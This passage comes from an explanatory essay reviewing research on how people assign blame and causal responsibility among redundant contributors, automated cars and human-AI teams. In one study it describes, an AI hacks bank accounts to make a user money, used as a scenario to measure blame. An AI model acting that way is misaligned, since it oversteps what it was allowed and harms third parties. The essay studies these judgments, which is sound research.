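where each n is the number of changes along one route. The dessert chef's N is therefore 1 / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1, which raises the chef's responsibility from 1/3 to 1/2. In a third experiment, with 40 people and a different team, the revised formula correctly predicted which of two players would get more blame when the original formula had them equal.

### How important someone seemed beforehand

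Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) offer a broader explanation in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. They distinguish pivotality, which is how close a player came to making the difference, from criticality, which is how important the player seemed before anyone acted. A player whom the team cannot win without has a criticality of 1. If any one of several players could do a job, each has a criticality of 1 divided by the number of those players.

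Another 40 people first rated how critical a player was in various teams. This simple rule had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings, compared with 0.62 for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. That measure gives one of two players the same score whether the team needs both or only one, but people think the player is more critical when the team needs both.

The same people then judged how responsible player A was for 36 team results, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one set, the team always needed A, so A's criticality stayed the same, and each time A failed and the team lost. A's average rating was 48 when two other players would have had to change to make A pivotal, 58 when one would, and 82 or 90 when A was already pivotal. In another set, A was equally far from being pivotal in two teams, but was rated 54 in the team that needed A and 31 in the team that didn't. People's ratings had a correlation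 of 0.90 with a model that combined both factors, 0.77 with the 1/(k + 1) formula alone, and 0.67 with criticality alone.

The two factors can conflict. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* describes two teams of two in which both players fail. Either player alone could have saved the first team, which needed only one success, but not the second, which needed two. People still blamed a player more in the second team.

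In the filter example, a harmless request needs both approvals, so the reviewer is more critical to letting it through than to blocking a harmful one. Judging by the games, people might therefore blame the reviewer more when both reviewer and filter refuse a harmless request than when both approve a harmful one. This is odd because, under the but-for test, neither refusal is a cause of the first outcome, while both approvals are causes of the second. However, losing a round was equally bad in both games, whereas letting a harmful request through is usually worse than refusing a harmless one.

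Lagnado and Gerstenberg also presented the same situations with people paying into a shared fund, people taking money from one, and parts of a machine. Between 30 and 38 people judged each version, and their average ratings correlated with those for the team game at 0.89 to 0.95. So on average, people judge redundant machine parts much as they judge redundant teammates. Individuals differed widely, though, with some considering only pivotality and others only criticality.

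Lagnado and Gerstenberg suggest that people may disagree about what responsibility is for. Someone who thinks responsibility should not depend on luck will ignore how well a person's teammates happened to do, while someone who wants it to explain the result will take their performance into account.

Barbara Spellman and Alexandra Kincannon studied the classic case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment. Participants rated each shooter as more of a cause when either shot was enough to kill than when both were needed. This is the reverse of the but-for verdict. But a shot that can kill alone is also more damaging, and participants may have been responding to that.

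### Drivers and automated cars

Most experiments with a human and a machine have been about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine.

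In the other kind of story, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. When both were at fault, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, although the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories, including some with two humans or two machines | 16.9 |
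| 2 | 382 | Short stories with one human and one machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Stories in which someone would die either way | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Similar articles, shown to a representative US sample | 2.6 |

The first study also shows that how much people blame a machine depends on its partner. A machine that was the main driver got 68 points of blame when another machine was monitoring it, but 57 for the same mistake when a human was. The fifth study is the best guide to what the American public thinks, and it found a small but real gap of 2.6 points.

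In these crashes, either driver could have saved the pedestrian by swerving, so each driver's error was necessary for the death (a but-for cause). The crashes resemble the 2 harmful requests that both the filter and the reviewer approve, not the 72 that both refuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about redundancy. If people judge a machine less harshly when its error was necessary for a death, they may do the same when its error was one of two that were each enough to cause the death.

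People may also blame a driver who had little chance of preventing the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

### Newer work on humans and AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar shift of responsibility towards the human in bank lending. In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, a two-member lending team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story left unclear which member had caused it. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that employee. The data suggest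 this is because people think an AI has less freedom to decide for itself.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in which 780 people read about an AI that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. Participants held a nurse about equally responsible under two arrangements that companies use, one in which the AI needed the nurse's approval and one in which the nurse could only override it. Their ratings of the nurse were very different when the nurse had no control once the system was running. This fits the but-for test, since the nurse could have prevented the mistake in the first two arrangements. Ratings of the AI were about the same in all three.

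Other studies don't find that people favour machines. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and treated humans and machines alike. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. In one version of the story in a second study, the user ordered the hacking, and participants gave the AI 47 points and the user 87. But they thought the theft was about as likely to have happened without the AI as without the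 user, so the large gap in blame can't come from a belief that the user made more difference. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, people rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

### The missing experiment

None of these newer studies clearly tests overdetermination between a human and an AI. The nurse and the AI both had to fail for the outcome to occur, the user and the AI formed a causal chain, and the bank stories did not specify the cause. The agents in the study by Meier and colleagues acted independently, but that doesn't mean either action would have been enough. The triangle game comes closest, because a person and a computer player could each lose the round with a bad answer. But the computer players had names like John and Kathy, and Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not report whether people judged themselves differently from computer players that gave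 the same answer.

A simple experiment could fill this gap. Suppose a bank lends only if both of its checkers approve, and both wrongly refuse a qualified applicant. Some participants would read that both checkers are human, and others that the second is an AI. In another version, the bank refuses a loan only if both checkers do, so each refusal is necessary. Comparing how much participants blame the first checker in the four stories would show whether they blame a human more when the other checker is an AI, and whether the increase is as large when the human's refusal made no difference.

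### Should designers follow these judgments?

Experiments like these are good evidence that people hold contributors responsible even when they did not change the outcome, and that people care what role each contributor had. But predicting people's ratings does not make a formula the right way to measure control. Even if most people gave a redundant reviewer 83% of the blame they gave a pivotal one, a company could still remove the redundant reviewer without losing anything.

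The judgments also respond to factors that a measure of control should ignore. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. Similarly, readers of an accident report could blame the driver more if it included little about the people who built the car. Reluctance to blame machines would also shift blame onto the driver.

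Public opinion is still worth taking into account. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that if rules assign responsibility in ways that seem unintuitive, people may see them as arbitrary or unfair and be less willing to follow them. That is a reason to explain a rule well, and perhaps to choose the more intuitive of two equally good rules, but it does not justify adopting a rule that blames drivers for crashes they could hardly have avoided.

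Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when the driver and the car both err. This would give carmakers less reason to improve their cars, and they suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead. The bias looks less serious in their representative sample, where the gap was small, than in their first studies. But jurors hear far more about a crash than a short article contains, so the gap in a real trial could be larger or smaller.
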